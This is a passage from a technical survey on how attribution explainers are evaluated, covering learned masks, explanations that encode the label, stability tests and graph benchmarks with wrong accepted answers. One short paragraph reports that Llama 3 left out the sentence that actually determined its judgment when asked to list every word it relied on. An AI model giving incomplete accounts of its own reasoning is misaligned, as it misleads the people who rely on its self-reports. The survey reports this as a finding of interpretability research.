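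The repairs have reduced disagreement between versions of the same test more than disagreement between different tests. Integrated Gradients ranks below random on ImageNet under ROAR, but well above random under Cai and colleagues' test for the same type of network. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since necessary features and sufficient features can differ. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

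A good deletion score without retraining shows that the model's output falls when a particular replacement covers the highlighted features. The tester needs to compare this fall with the effect of random deletions of the same size and a similar shape to know whether the choice of features mattered. The score does not rule out reliance on lower-ranked features, because the model may treat them as substitutes for the highlighted ones. A good score after retraining shows that the deleted features held information about the class that the remaining features could not replace.

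## Explainers that fit noise: learned masks and unstable explanations

Some explainers search directly for features that would do well in a deletion test. They look for a mask, a small selection of features that preserves the model's prediction when all the others are removed. The search may find the evidence the model used or a selection that preserves the prediction by accident.

### How an explainer learns a mask

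Let the mask $m$ have an entry between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for each feature, and let $\hat y$ be the model's prediction for the full input $x$. A typical objective is

$$\min_m\; -\log p\big(\hat y \mid m \odot x\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask entry. The first term is small if the model still gives $\hat y$ a high probability, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for each feature kept. There are too many selections to try them all, so the explainer starts from fractional entries and adjusts them by gradient descent.

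*GNNExplainer* (2019) fits a new mask of this kind to each prediction of a graph neural network. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge and a second mask for the node features. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes the goal as maximising the mutual information between the prediction and the part of the graph that remains after masking.

PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one network that outputs masks for all inputs, which makes each new explanation much faster. The network gives each edge a number $\omega_{ij}$. During training, as *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets out, the edge's weight is

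$$e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\tau$ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. The randomness makes the explainer try different selections, while the smooth formula still allows gradient descent. The loss has the same two parts as before.

L2X ("learning to explain") also trains one network, the selector, to choose features for all inputs. But it does not use the original model to judge the choice. It trains a second network, the predictor, to recover the label $y$ from the selected features, and it trains the two together:

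$$\max_{\text{selector},\,\text{predictor}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big], \qquad S = \text{selector}(x), \quad |S| = k$$

To explain a model and not the data, $y$ has to be the model's output.

### Why the search can fit noise

There are 593,775 ways to select six edges from a graph with 30. Suppose the real evidence raises the raw score of the predicted class by 3, and every other selection changes it by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If those amounts were independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of these other selections would raise the score by about 4.8 on average, and the optimiser would pick it over the real evidence. Overlapping selections have correlated effects, which lowers this figure, but fractional weights give the optimiser more options.

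Such accidents are likely, because a reduced graph is unlike the training data. The network described earlier classified a harmless carbon-chlorine fragment as mutagenic, and that fragment would satisfy the mask objective well.

Even when no mask works by accident, several can be equally good. In the OR example, keeping either feature preserves the output, so the optimiser's starting point can determine which one the user sees.

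A shared explainer uses the same weights for every graph, so it is less able to fit noise in any single one. However, it sees the whole input before selecting features, so its selection can carry information that the selected features lack.

### One pixel that gives away the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Suppose L2X may keep only one pixel of a handwritten digit. The selector can identify the digit and keep a different background pixel for each one, such as a corner pixel for every 0 and its neighbour for every 1. These pixels are all black, so their values don't help identify the digit, but the predictor, trained alongside the selector, learns which position stands for which digit. An explanation consisting of one blank pixel then satisfies the objective almost perfectly. INVASE, a similar method that penalises the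 number of selected features instead of fixing it, has the same weakness.

This happened in practice when L2X selected a single pixel on MNIST and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. Jethani and colleagues checked the selections with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen sets of pixels. Random selections carry no information about the digit, so EVAL-X can learn only from the pixels' values. Given the pixels that L2X had chosen, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, the same as always guessing 1, the most common digit. Nearly all of the 96% therefore came from which pixel L2X chose, rather than from the pixel's value.

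Their explainer REAL-X applies the same remedy during training. It trains the predictor on random selections of features and trains the selector against that predictor, so the selector cannot signal the label through its choice of features. Radiologists who compared explanations of chest X-rays also favoured REAL-X, although this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

### A definition of encoding

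Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this failure into a general definition. Let $x_v = a$ mean that the features in the set $v$ have the values $a$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the explainer selected exactly that set. An explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

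Someone who knows the values of the selected features can predict the label better if they also learn that the explainer selected those features.

One of their examples has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explainer uses $c$ to choose whether to show $a$ or $b$, whichever is relevant, but never shows $c$ itself. The value of $a$ alone predicts the label 70% of the time, because $a$ is relevant in half the cases and no better than chance in the rest. Someone who knows the explainer's rule can predict the label 90% of the time, because seeing $a$ selected reveals that $c = 1$.

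ROAR, the retraining test from the previous section, gives this explanation its best possible score because, once the relevant bit is deleted, the other two carry no information about the label. EVAL-X penalises encoding, but not enough to rank this explanation below every non-encoding one. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the label. This explanation gets −0.44, while always showing $c$ gets −0.69 and always showing $a$ gets −0.61.

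Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score, equal to $\alpha$ times the mutual information between $y$ and $E_v$ given the selected values. They call the result STRIPE-X and prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, an encoding explanation scores lower than a non-encoding one. In practice, other networks have to estimate the penalty, and a large $\alpha$ magnifies their errors.

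Even REAL-X encoded when it could select only one image patch. The test images had four patches, two showing a colour and two showing an animal, and the colour determined which animal counted for the label. REAL-X always selected the animal that counted and left out the colour. This fault is much milder than selecting a blank pixel, because the selected patch did show relevant evidence and no single patch could have shown both the colour and the animal. The user could still wrongly conclude that the colour was irrelevant.

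Llama 3, a language model from 2024, made the same omission when it was asked to select every word it had relied on to judge short film reviews. Some of the reviews ended with an instruction to swap their two adjectives. On more than 70% of the data, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

### Encoding in self-explaining graph networks

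Some graph networks have a built-in selector and classifier, and the part of the graph that the selector picks serves as the explanation. These are not post-hoc methods, but they train a selector and a predictor together, as L2X does. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that five such designs can reach the lowest possible loss with meaningless explanations. In the paper's example, the task is to say whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green one otherwise.

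The researchers found explanations of this kind after ordinary training. On digits converted into graphs, a network called SMGNN was 86.8% accurate but highlighted the background. Another, GSAT, was 94.7% accurate and highlighted the digits, so the failure is common but not inevitable.

To detect it, Azzolin and colleagues add other parts of the original graph back to the explanation in many combinations and check whether the prediction ever changes. On the digits, this test (EST) rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations and 2.4% of GSAT's. It can also reject a good explanation just because one of the partial graphs is unusual. The team then deliberately trained networks to output green and violet nodes as explanations. EST rejected 48% to 49% of these, while a test that only removes edges, as SimOAR does, rejected at most 11%.

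### Unstable explainers and unstable models

Noise-fitting should make explanations unstable, so many researchers test whether an explanation changes when it should not. But an explanation may change for a good reason. Two explanations may differ because of the input, the trained model or the explainer's random choices, and only in the last case is the explainer clearly at fault. LIME has this problem. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites work showing that repeated runs on the same prediction give different explanations, because LIME draws its altered copies at random.

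Suppose two features are identical in the training data. One training run produces the model $f = x_1$ and another produces $f = x_2$. The models make the same predictions, but the correct attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) times the input. An explainer that gives the same attributions for both models is wrong about at least one.

A single model can be unstable too. For $f(x) = \sin(50x)$, the output is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x \approx 0.063$, but the gradient is 50 at the first and −50 at the second. Both gradients are correct, even though a small change in the input reverses the sign and leaves the output the same.

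### Graph explainers under noise

In *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023) changed some of the training labels, trained graph neural networks on them, and explained the networks' predictions with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They then removed the part of the graph that the explainer highlighted and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, accuracy often hardly changed, but removing the highlighted part typically lowered the probability by less than half as much as it did with correct labels. They conclude that a robust model does not guarantee robust explanations.

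The table shows GNNExplainer's results on artificial graphs that each contain one of two small structures, or motifs. The last column is a simple calculation of how far the predicted probability would fall at each noise level if the explainer were perfect. It assumes that the network reproduces the label frequencies in its training data and gives each class a probability of 0.5 once the motif is gone. With 25% of the labels flipped, the fall is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

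| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Measured fall | Fall with a perfect explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 0.486 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 99.0% | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50.5% | −0.002 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0% | 0.209 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.477 | 0.50 |

The measured values follow the calculation closely, including the recovery once most labels are inverted. The network's lower confidence can therefore account for nearly the whole effect, and Zhong and colleagues suggest it as the main cause. In one molecule, PGExplainer missed the relevant nitro group when half the labels were wrong but found it when all of them were wrong. Labels that are half wrong are no better than coin flips, so training on them does not teach the network to use the nitro group.

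The results do not show that the explanations were good, either. Without label noise, keeping only the highlighted part of the graph lowered the probability by 0.486, exactly as much as removing that part. Either GNNExplainer had not found what the network needed, or the network could not handle partial graphs.

In *Are Graph Neural Network Explainers Robust to Graph Noises?*, Li, Verma and colleagues added random edges to the graphs a trained network had to classify, without retraining the network. When they added edges anywhere in a graph, accuracy fell and the explanations got worse. When they added edges only between unimportant nodes, accuracy stayed stable, but the explanations from GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem still got worse.

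The second result is better evidence against the explainers because the model stayed the same. But Li and colleagues used chemistry or how the data were generated, rather than the network itself, to decide which nodes were unimportant. The new edges may have changed how the network reached its answer, and the probabilities that their measures depend on can change even when accuracy is stable.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained graph neural networks to tell two kinds of random graph apart. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links join nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few very large hubs. Each node had four features: its number of links (degree), its neighbours' average degree, how often its neighbours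 are linked to each other, and its core number, which measures how deep it lies in the densely connected part of the graph.

Every network reached 100% accuracy. Based on network theory, the researchers expected degree to matter most, but GNNExplainer often ranked the neighbours' degree and the core number at least as high. The scores also changed with the random seed, sometimes drastically.

The mismatch with theory is weak evidence against GNNExplainer. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density. A network could separate the two kinds of graph perfectly by core number alone, and a high score for core number would then be correct.

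The variation between seeds is also ambiguous, as Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge. A new seed may lead to a network that uses different features, or it may lead GNNExplainer to a different mask. Running GNNExplainer several times on one fixed network would measure the second effect by itself. For someone who wants to learn what distinguishes the graphs, the result is a warning in either case, since one trained network's scores do not carry over to the next. (GNNExplainer's near-random accuracy on some synthetic benchmarks is a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

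### Changing the image but not the prediction

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite tests how stable attributions are when an image is altered. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They compared attributions only if the network's top class stayed the same, because an explanation of a different prediction ought to differ. They used four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets.

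The table gives the ImageNet averages. A rank correlation of 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The overlap is the number of entries in the top 100 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 100 of either. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
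| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets, partly because its map is coarse. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 pixels, so a shift of 20 pixels moves the object by less than one cell. The test does not rotate or shift the maps back before comparing them, so a detailed attribution that correctly moves with the object counts as unstable.

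The filter also ignores changes in confidence, and the $\sin(50x)$ example shows that a correct attribution can reverse even if the output stays exactly the same. For the COCO photographs, the team gave each network a new, untrained final layer, so those attributions explain meaningless class scores.

The reported shares of images that passed the filter are also inconsistent. The highest shares for the five changes, across all networks and datasets, average 41%, yet the figure for ImageNet is 63.3%. The ranking of methods is clearer, but it measures only stability, so an explainer that always returned the same map would get a perfect score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a perfectly stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant features.

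### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that explainers sometimes work backwards, highlighting whatever correlates with the output instead of what produced it. They call this explanatory inversion. Their score combines the reliance $R$, the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the feature is altered, with a faithfulness measure $F$, the average change in output when each feature is altered, weighted by attribution:

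$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

A score of 0 is ideal and 1 is complete inversion. For a linear model, changing feature $j$ changes the output and the feature's gradient-times-input score by the same amount, so $R$ is 1 and the inversion score is at least 0.71. These attributions are nevertheless each feature's exact contribution to the output. The measure therefore penalises methods for a property that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have by design.

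Their other test, which is easier to interpret, adds a feature after training that tracks the model's output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image in one class. The model never learned to use the pixel, so the pixel should score near zero, but LIME and SHAP were among the methods that scored such features too highly. As with the earlier watermarks, part of the score may be correct if the model does react to the pixel.

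Tan and colleagues also propose a fix called Reproduce-by-Poking. It changes each feature slightly several times without changing the prediction, recomputes the attributions and treats scores that move a lot as unreliable. On synthetic data it reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average. It would also treat the gradient of $\sin(50x)$ as unreliable, even though the instability comes from the model itself.

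## Graph benchmarks whose accepted answer was wrong

Most tests of graph explainers score each explanation by how well it matches an accepted answer, usually a small structure that the benchmark's designers planted in the graph. But the network may have learned to predict the labels without using that structure, in which case an accurate explanation scores poorly.

A graph neural network (GNN) processes data made up of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node $v$ starts with a list of features. In every layer, it collects the lists of its neighbours $N(v)$ and combines them with its own, for example like this:

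$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{update}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

After three layers, a node's list depends on everything up to three steps away, an area called its receptive field. The network classifies a node from that node's final list, and a whole graph from the sum or average of all the lists.

### The house benchmark

The paper that introduced GNNExplainer also introduced the usual test. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the test's datasets. BA-Shapes starts with a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links. It adds 80 "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, and some random edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node cycles to a binary tree,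 and the network has to identify the nodes in the cycles.

A third dataset, BA-2Motifs, came with PGExplainer. Each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and the network has to classify the graph by which one it contains. In all three datasets, the accepted answer is the house or cycle, and an explainer scores well if it ranks those edges above the rest. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that later explainers were mostly tested on the same datasets or close variants.

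The accepted answer describes how the designers assigned the labels. A network can reach perfect accuracy using any rule that gives the same labels, and nothing in its training favours the designers' rule.

### Five ways the answer can be wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) described the problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to Chaszczewicz, they identified several pitfalls, and later work provides clear examples.

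The evidence for a class may lie in a bias term. A network distinguishing houses from cycles can predict "cycle" by default and switch to "house" when it detects one. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built *DT+GNN*, a GNN whose steps are small decision trees that a person can read. It classified BA-2Motifs perfectly with a single rule: if at least five nodes are in the "house" state, the graph contains a house; otherwise, it contains a cycle. Its explanation for a house marked the whole house, but its explanation for a cycle marked only one of the cycle's five nodes. The benchmark would count the cycle explanation as a failure, even though the network had not learned to detect cycles.

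The planted structure may contain more evidence than the network needs. Tree-Cycles attaches cycles to a balanced binary tree, in which only the root has exactly two links. The readable network therefore recognised cycle nodes by their neighbours, which have exactly two links each. It decided after two layers, before information could travel round the whole cycle. Müller and colleagues argue that the explanation should leave out the unused part of the cycle, although the accepted answer includes it.

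A method that ignores the neural network may also recover the accepted answer. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to the node being classified. It uses only the graph, yet *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that it did best on the synthetic benchmarks. This makes sense for BA-Shapes, where a node in a house is surrounded by the rest of the house. Like the edge detector in the image tests, Personalised PageRank can score well without explaining the neural network.

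An inaccurate network may not have learned to use the planted structure, in which case a good explainer should not highlight that structure.

Finally, the network's design may force it to use other parts of the graph. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type, divides the message between nodes $u$ and $v$ by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links plus one. Each shoulder of a house has three links, so the message between the shoulders has a weight of 1/4. If an edge also connects one shoulder to the base graph, the weight falls to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. That edge is not part of the house, but it affects the output, so an explainer that gives it a score is right about the network.

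### Half a house is enough

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested how much of the house motif a network needs to classify a node. They took a three-layer GCN trained on BA-Shapes, gave it only part of the graph around a node, and measured the entropy of its prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when the network is confident.

| Part of the graph kept | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
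|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the network was barely more confident when given the house than when given the node alone. For left shoulder nodes, the house's triangle alone and its square alone each gave the correct class in nearly all cases, with entropies about as low as for the whole house. The triangle has three of the house's six edges, so an explainer that returned only the triangle would have found enough evidence for the prediction but recovered just half of the accepted answer.

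The entropies also show that the network was unsure about top nodes, even when given its whole receptive field. Its entropy there was 1.31, while four equally likely classes would give 1.39 with natural logarithms or 2 in bits. An explainer may fail on those nodes because there is no evidence to find.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose choosing the accepted answer separately for each network, by trying many parts of the graph and keeping the one that gives the most confident correct prediction. But GNNExplainer searches for almost the same thing when it learns its mask, so the new answer would favour GNNExplainer and similar explainers. It would also depend on the network's predictions on fragments unlike its training graphs.

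The usual measure of success, AUROC, also makes explanations look better than they are. Suppose a graph has six house edges and 300 others, and an explainer ranks six of the others above the entire house. Its AUROC is $294/300 = 0.98$, even though none of its top six edges is correct. For GNNExplainer on shoulder nodes, the AUROC was 0.98, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the highlighted edges are correct, was only 0.51. Its top six edges contained about half of the house. Testers usually choose six because they know the size of the house, but a user with real data doesn't know how many edges to select.

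Even those six edges often failed to preserve the prediction. Across BA-Shapes, the network changed its answer in 19% of cases when given only GNNExplainer's final selection, and in 66% of cases for top nodes. The figure for PGExplainer was 18%.

### Counting edges instead of finding the house

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rule that solves three common benchmarks perfectly. Their four datasets all use Barabási–Albert base graphs:

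- **BA2Motif:** a house or a five-node cycle.
- **BA2grid:** a 3-by-3 grid or nothing.
- **GridHouse:** both a grid and a house, or only one of them.
- **HouseColors:** at least one green house or at least one blue house.

The second rule uses only the average degree, the mean number of links per node. The table gives its range in each class.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
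| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

The BA2Motif figures fit a base graph that is a tree with 20 nodes and 19 edges, plus one edge that attaches the five-node structure. A cycle adds five edges, for a total of 25, and a house adds six, for a total of 26. Each edge has two ends, so the average degree across all 25 nodes is $50/25 = 2$ with a cycle and $52/25 = 2.08$ with a house. The totals differ, so a network can tell the classes apart just by counting edges.

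The team trained three networks on each dataset, and all of them classified every test graph correctly. GIN and GC are convolutional networks, with separate trained weights for each layer. GESN is a recursive network that repeatedly applies one layer with random, untrained weights. The team explained the predictions with GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and CAM. CAM splits the class score into a sum of contributions from the nodes and uses these as the attribution.

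They then scored the attributions by AUROC against two answers. The official answer is the planted structure. The other is based on the degree rule, for which they counted nodes with more than three links as relevant because those nodes raise the average.

| Dataset and network | CAM, official | CAM, degree | Integrated Gradients, official | Integrated Gradients, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif, GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
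| BA2Motif, GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| BA2Motif, GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid, GC | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| GridHouse, GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse, GC | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 1.0 |

The explanations are the same under both answers. For GIN on BA2Motif, changing the answer takes Integrated Gradients from a perfect score to one below chance. For GESN, the change takes CAM from a mediocre score to a perfect one. A score on these benchmarks therefore depends on both the explainer and whether the network learned the rule that the answer assumes. A developer who tested CAM only on GESN, using the official answer, would have rejected it for a fault it may not have.

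Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule and that the two convolutional networks learned the planted structures. Results on HouseColors support the first claim. Average degree doesn't help classify graphs in that benchmark, and CAM scored 0.994 for GESN against the official answer, so CAM can find the planted houses when GESN has to use them.

The evidence for the convolutional networks is weaker. On BA2Motif, the explanations of GC fit the degree rule better than the official answer under both methods. For GIN on BA2grid and GridHouse, the explanations from CAM fit the official answer better, while those from Integrated Gradients fit the degree rule better. The paper suggests that gradients are biased towards well-connected nodes when the node features contain no information, as in these datasets.

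Treating node degree as the correct answer also has a weakness that Faber and colleagues warned about, because ranking nodes by their number of links scores 1.0 for any network. The paper infers what the networks learned from the same explanations it evaluates. A more direct test, which needs no explainer, would be to take a BA2Motif graph with a cycle and add one edge elsewhere, raising its average degree to 2.08. A network that relies on average degree should then change its prediction to "house", while one that recognises houses should not.

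GNNExplainer scored between 0.367 and 0.887 under the official answer, often close to chance, and the team excluded it from further analysis as unreliable. That judgement depends partly on the official answer, which the team had just questioned. If GESN was counting links on BA2Motif, GNNExplainer's score of 0.367 for that network is weak evidence that the explainer failed. But on HouseColors, GNNExplainer scored only 0.517 for GIN, while CAM and Integrated Gradients both scored at least 0.99, so GIN very probably used the houses and GNNExplainer missed them.

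The second rule may also help explain why Amara and colleagues found that deleting random edges often did as much damage as deleting the accepted answer. This happened on BA-2Motifs, among other datasets, and a network that counts edges should be affected about equally by the loss of any edge.

### When a wrong explanation matches the answer

A faulty answer can also make an explainer look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, created MixMotif, a dataset in which they can link each planted structure to a particular type of base graph. A network trained on the linked version can use the base graph as a shortcut. PGExplainer produced much the same explanations for this network as for one trained on unlinked data, and they still closely matched the planted structures, so they would score well on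 the usual benchmark. If the network relied on the base graph, the explanations missed the shortcut. As with planted watermarks, though, the availability of a shortcut doesn't prove that a network depends on it.

Benchmarks built from real molecules have the same problem. Many papers treat a nitro group, NO₂, as the correct explanation of why a molecule in the MUTAG dataset is mutagenic. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes. A rule that counts links reaches 89% accuracy, compared with 88% for an ordinary GNN. Müller and colleagues trace part of the confusion to papers that use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, but call it MUTAG.

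### Replacement benchmarks

To avoid these pitfalls, Faber and colleagues introduced three benchmarks: infection, community and negative evidence. The infection and negative evidence benchmarks show how a task can tightly limit what information the network can use. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both.

In the infection benchmark, a graph has 1,000 nodes joined at random, of which 50 are infected. The network classifies each node by the length of the shortest directed path to it from an infected node, from 0 to 4 or "5 or more". The accepted answer for the explanation is that path. He and colleagues tested only nodes with a single shortest path, so breaking any edge of that path changes the correct class. They also left out the class "5 or more", because the evidence for it is the absence of a short path, which no particular part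 of the graph can show. Their network had perfect accuracy on the test graph.

They used this benchmark to compare two methods that search for the most relevant path through the network's layers. An exact search recovered 99.07% of the true paths, while an earlier approximate search recovered 91.12%. In the failure they show, the approximate search left the true path in the third layer. Such an error would have been less clear on the house benchmark, where an explainer can miss part of the house and still be right about the network.

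The negative evidence benchmark has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. The network has to say whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. It has one linear layer and no bias terms, so it can solve the task by computing

$$f(v) = \#\text{red neighbours} - \#\text{blue neighbours}$$

If a node has three red neighbours and two blue ones, the output is 1. Each red edge should score 1, each blue edge −1 and each grey edge 0. The gradient with respect to the edges gives these scores, but GNNExplainer scores both blue and grey edges 0. A user would conclude that the blue neighbours were irrelevant, even though they nearly reversed the decision.

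He and colleagues prove why this happens. The best mask fully keeps an edge if strengthening it always raises the predicted class's score, and removes the edge if strengthening it always lowers that score. Grey edges have almost no effect on the output, but the penalty on mask size pushes them to zero too. GNNExplainer's masks therefore nearly matched a list of the edges with positive gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998.

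The same proof suggests running GNNExplainer a second time for the opposite class, which finds the blue edges, and subtracting the second mask from the first. The result has a similarity of 0.974 with the correct signed scores. This repair is less straightforward with more classes. In a version with red, blue and green nodes, the network learned separate evidence for each colour, and the gradients for red no longer marked the other colours as negative.

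Faber and colleagues compared explainers on the three benchmarks, and no method succeeded on all of them. According to Chaszczewicz, the gradient methods had mixed results, and GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which were designed for graphs, did poorly. The negative evidence benchmark is the most convincing of the three because its network's formula is simple enough to check, but that simplicity also makes the network the least like those people use.

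### GraphXAI's generated graphs

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) took a different approach with GraphXAI, a software library published in 2023. Its generator, ShapeGGen, builds custom graphs and supplies an accepted answer for each node. To make the standard graph, which has 13,150 nodes, the generator creates 1,200 houses, grows a small graph around each and joins the pieces. A node's label depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. Each node also has 11 features, four of which are related to its label.

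The design allows for some of the pitfalls. Every node has at least one house nearby, so each class has something to highlight. If several answers are valid, as when a molecule contains two benzene rings, the explainer is compared with each one and gets its best score:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{|\text{highlighted} \cap g|}{|\text{highlighted} \cup g|}$$

This works for alternatives that the designers know about. It would not have helped with the degree rule, which nobody had listed.

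Agarwal and colleagues say that the generator avoids redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial answers, but its construction does not guarantee this. The label depends on houses that touch the immediate neighbourhood, while the accepted answer includes every house node within three steps, so some nodes counted as correct do not affect the label. A network can also predict "one house" by default and detect only whether there is a second. It can also use the four informative features to predict the label. The paper does not report how accurate the networks were.

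The team tested eight explainers, keeping the top-scoring quarter of the nodes, edges or features. For nodes, SubgraphX, which searches for whole pieces of the graph, was the most accurate, with an overlap of 0.324. Random selection scored 0.148, and Integrated Gradients, PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer scored lower. The team also measured unfaithfulness, where lower is better, as $1 - e^{-KL}$. Here $KL$ is the divergence between the network's output for the full input and its output when only the highlighted part remains.

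| Data | Explainer | Overlap with the answer | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated graph, edges | Random | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| | GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| | SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| Benzene molecules | Random | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| | SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 |

The two measures give nearly opposite results. On the generated graph, PGExplainer matched the accepted answer less well than random edges did, but its edges best preserved the network's output. SubgraphX matched the answer best and preserved the output worst. On the benzene task, Integrated Gradients did worse than random when scored against the accepted answer, but better than all the other explainers on faithfulness. Either the networks used something other than the houses and rings, or the reduced graphs were so unusual that the networks'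 outputs on them meant little, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

The results for node features are also less clear than they look. The best method, the gradient, had an unfaithfulness of 0.015, compared with 0.016 for random features. Agarwal and colleagues call this weak. But 0.016 is already close to a perfect score of zero, so keeping a random quarter of the features hardly changed the output, and no explainer could have done much better than random. This is probably because the network got most of its information from the structure of the graph, in which case the four "informative" features were the wrong answer for this network.

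Explanations were also less faithful for larger planted structures. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower for triangles than for houses. Since the network may need only part of a house, some of this gap could again come from an error in the benchmark's accepted answer.

### Evaluating without an accepted answer

One solution is to drop the accepted answer and measure only how the network's output changes. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations by whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient for the prediction. This avoids imposing a rule that the network never learned, and it works on real data, where the true explanation is usually unknown.

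It is hard to show that such a score can be trusted. The paper supports its score by showing that it ranks explainers much as the accepted answers do on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. Fang and colleagues tested OAR similarly. If those accepted answers are wrong about the networks, agreement with them is weak support.

Without an accepted answer, a tester cannot independently tell whether an explanation is bad or the network is reacting oddly to an altered graph. Necessity is also misleading when evidence is redundant, as in the OR example.

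These scores also don't produce a stable ranking. *GraphFramEx* compared explainers on ten real datasets by how the network's output changed, and the simple gradient did best overall. The paper also offers a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but Chaszczewicz reports that the best explainer on a new dataset was one the tree did not recommend for any purpose.

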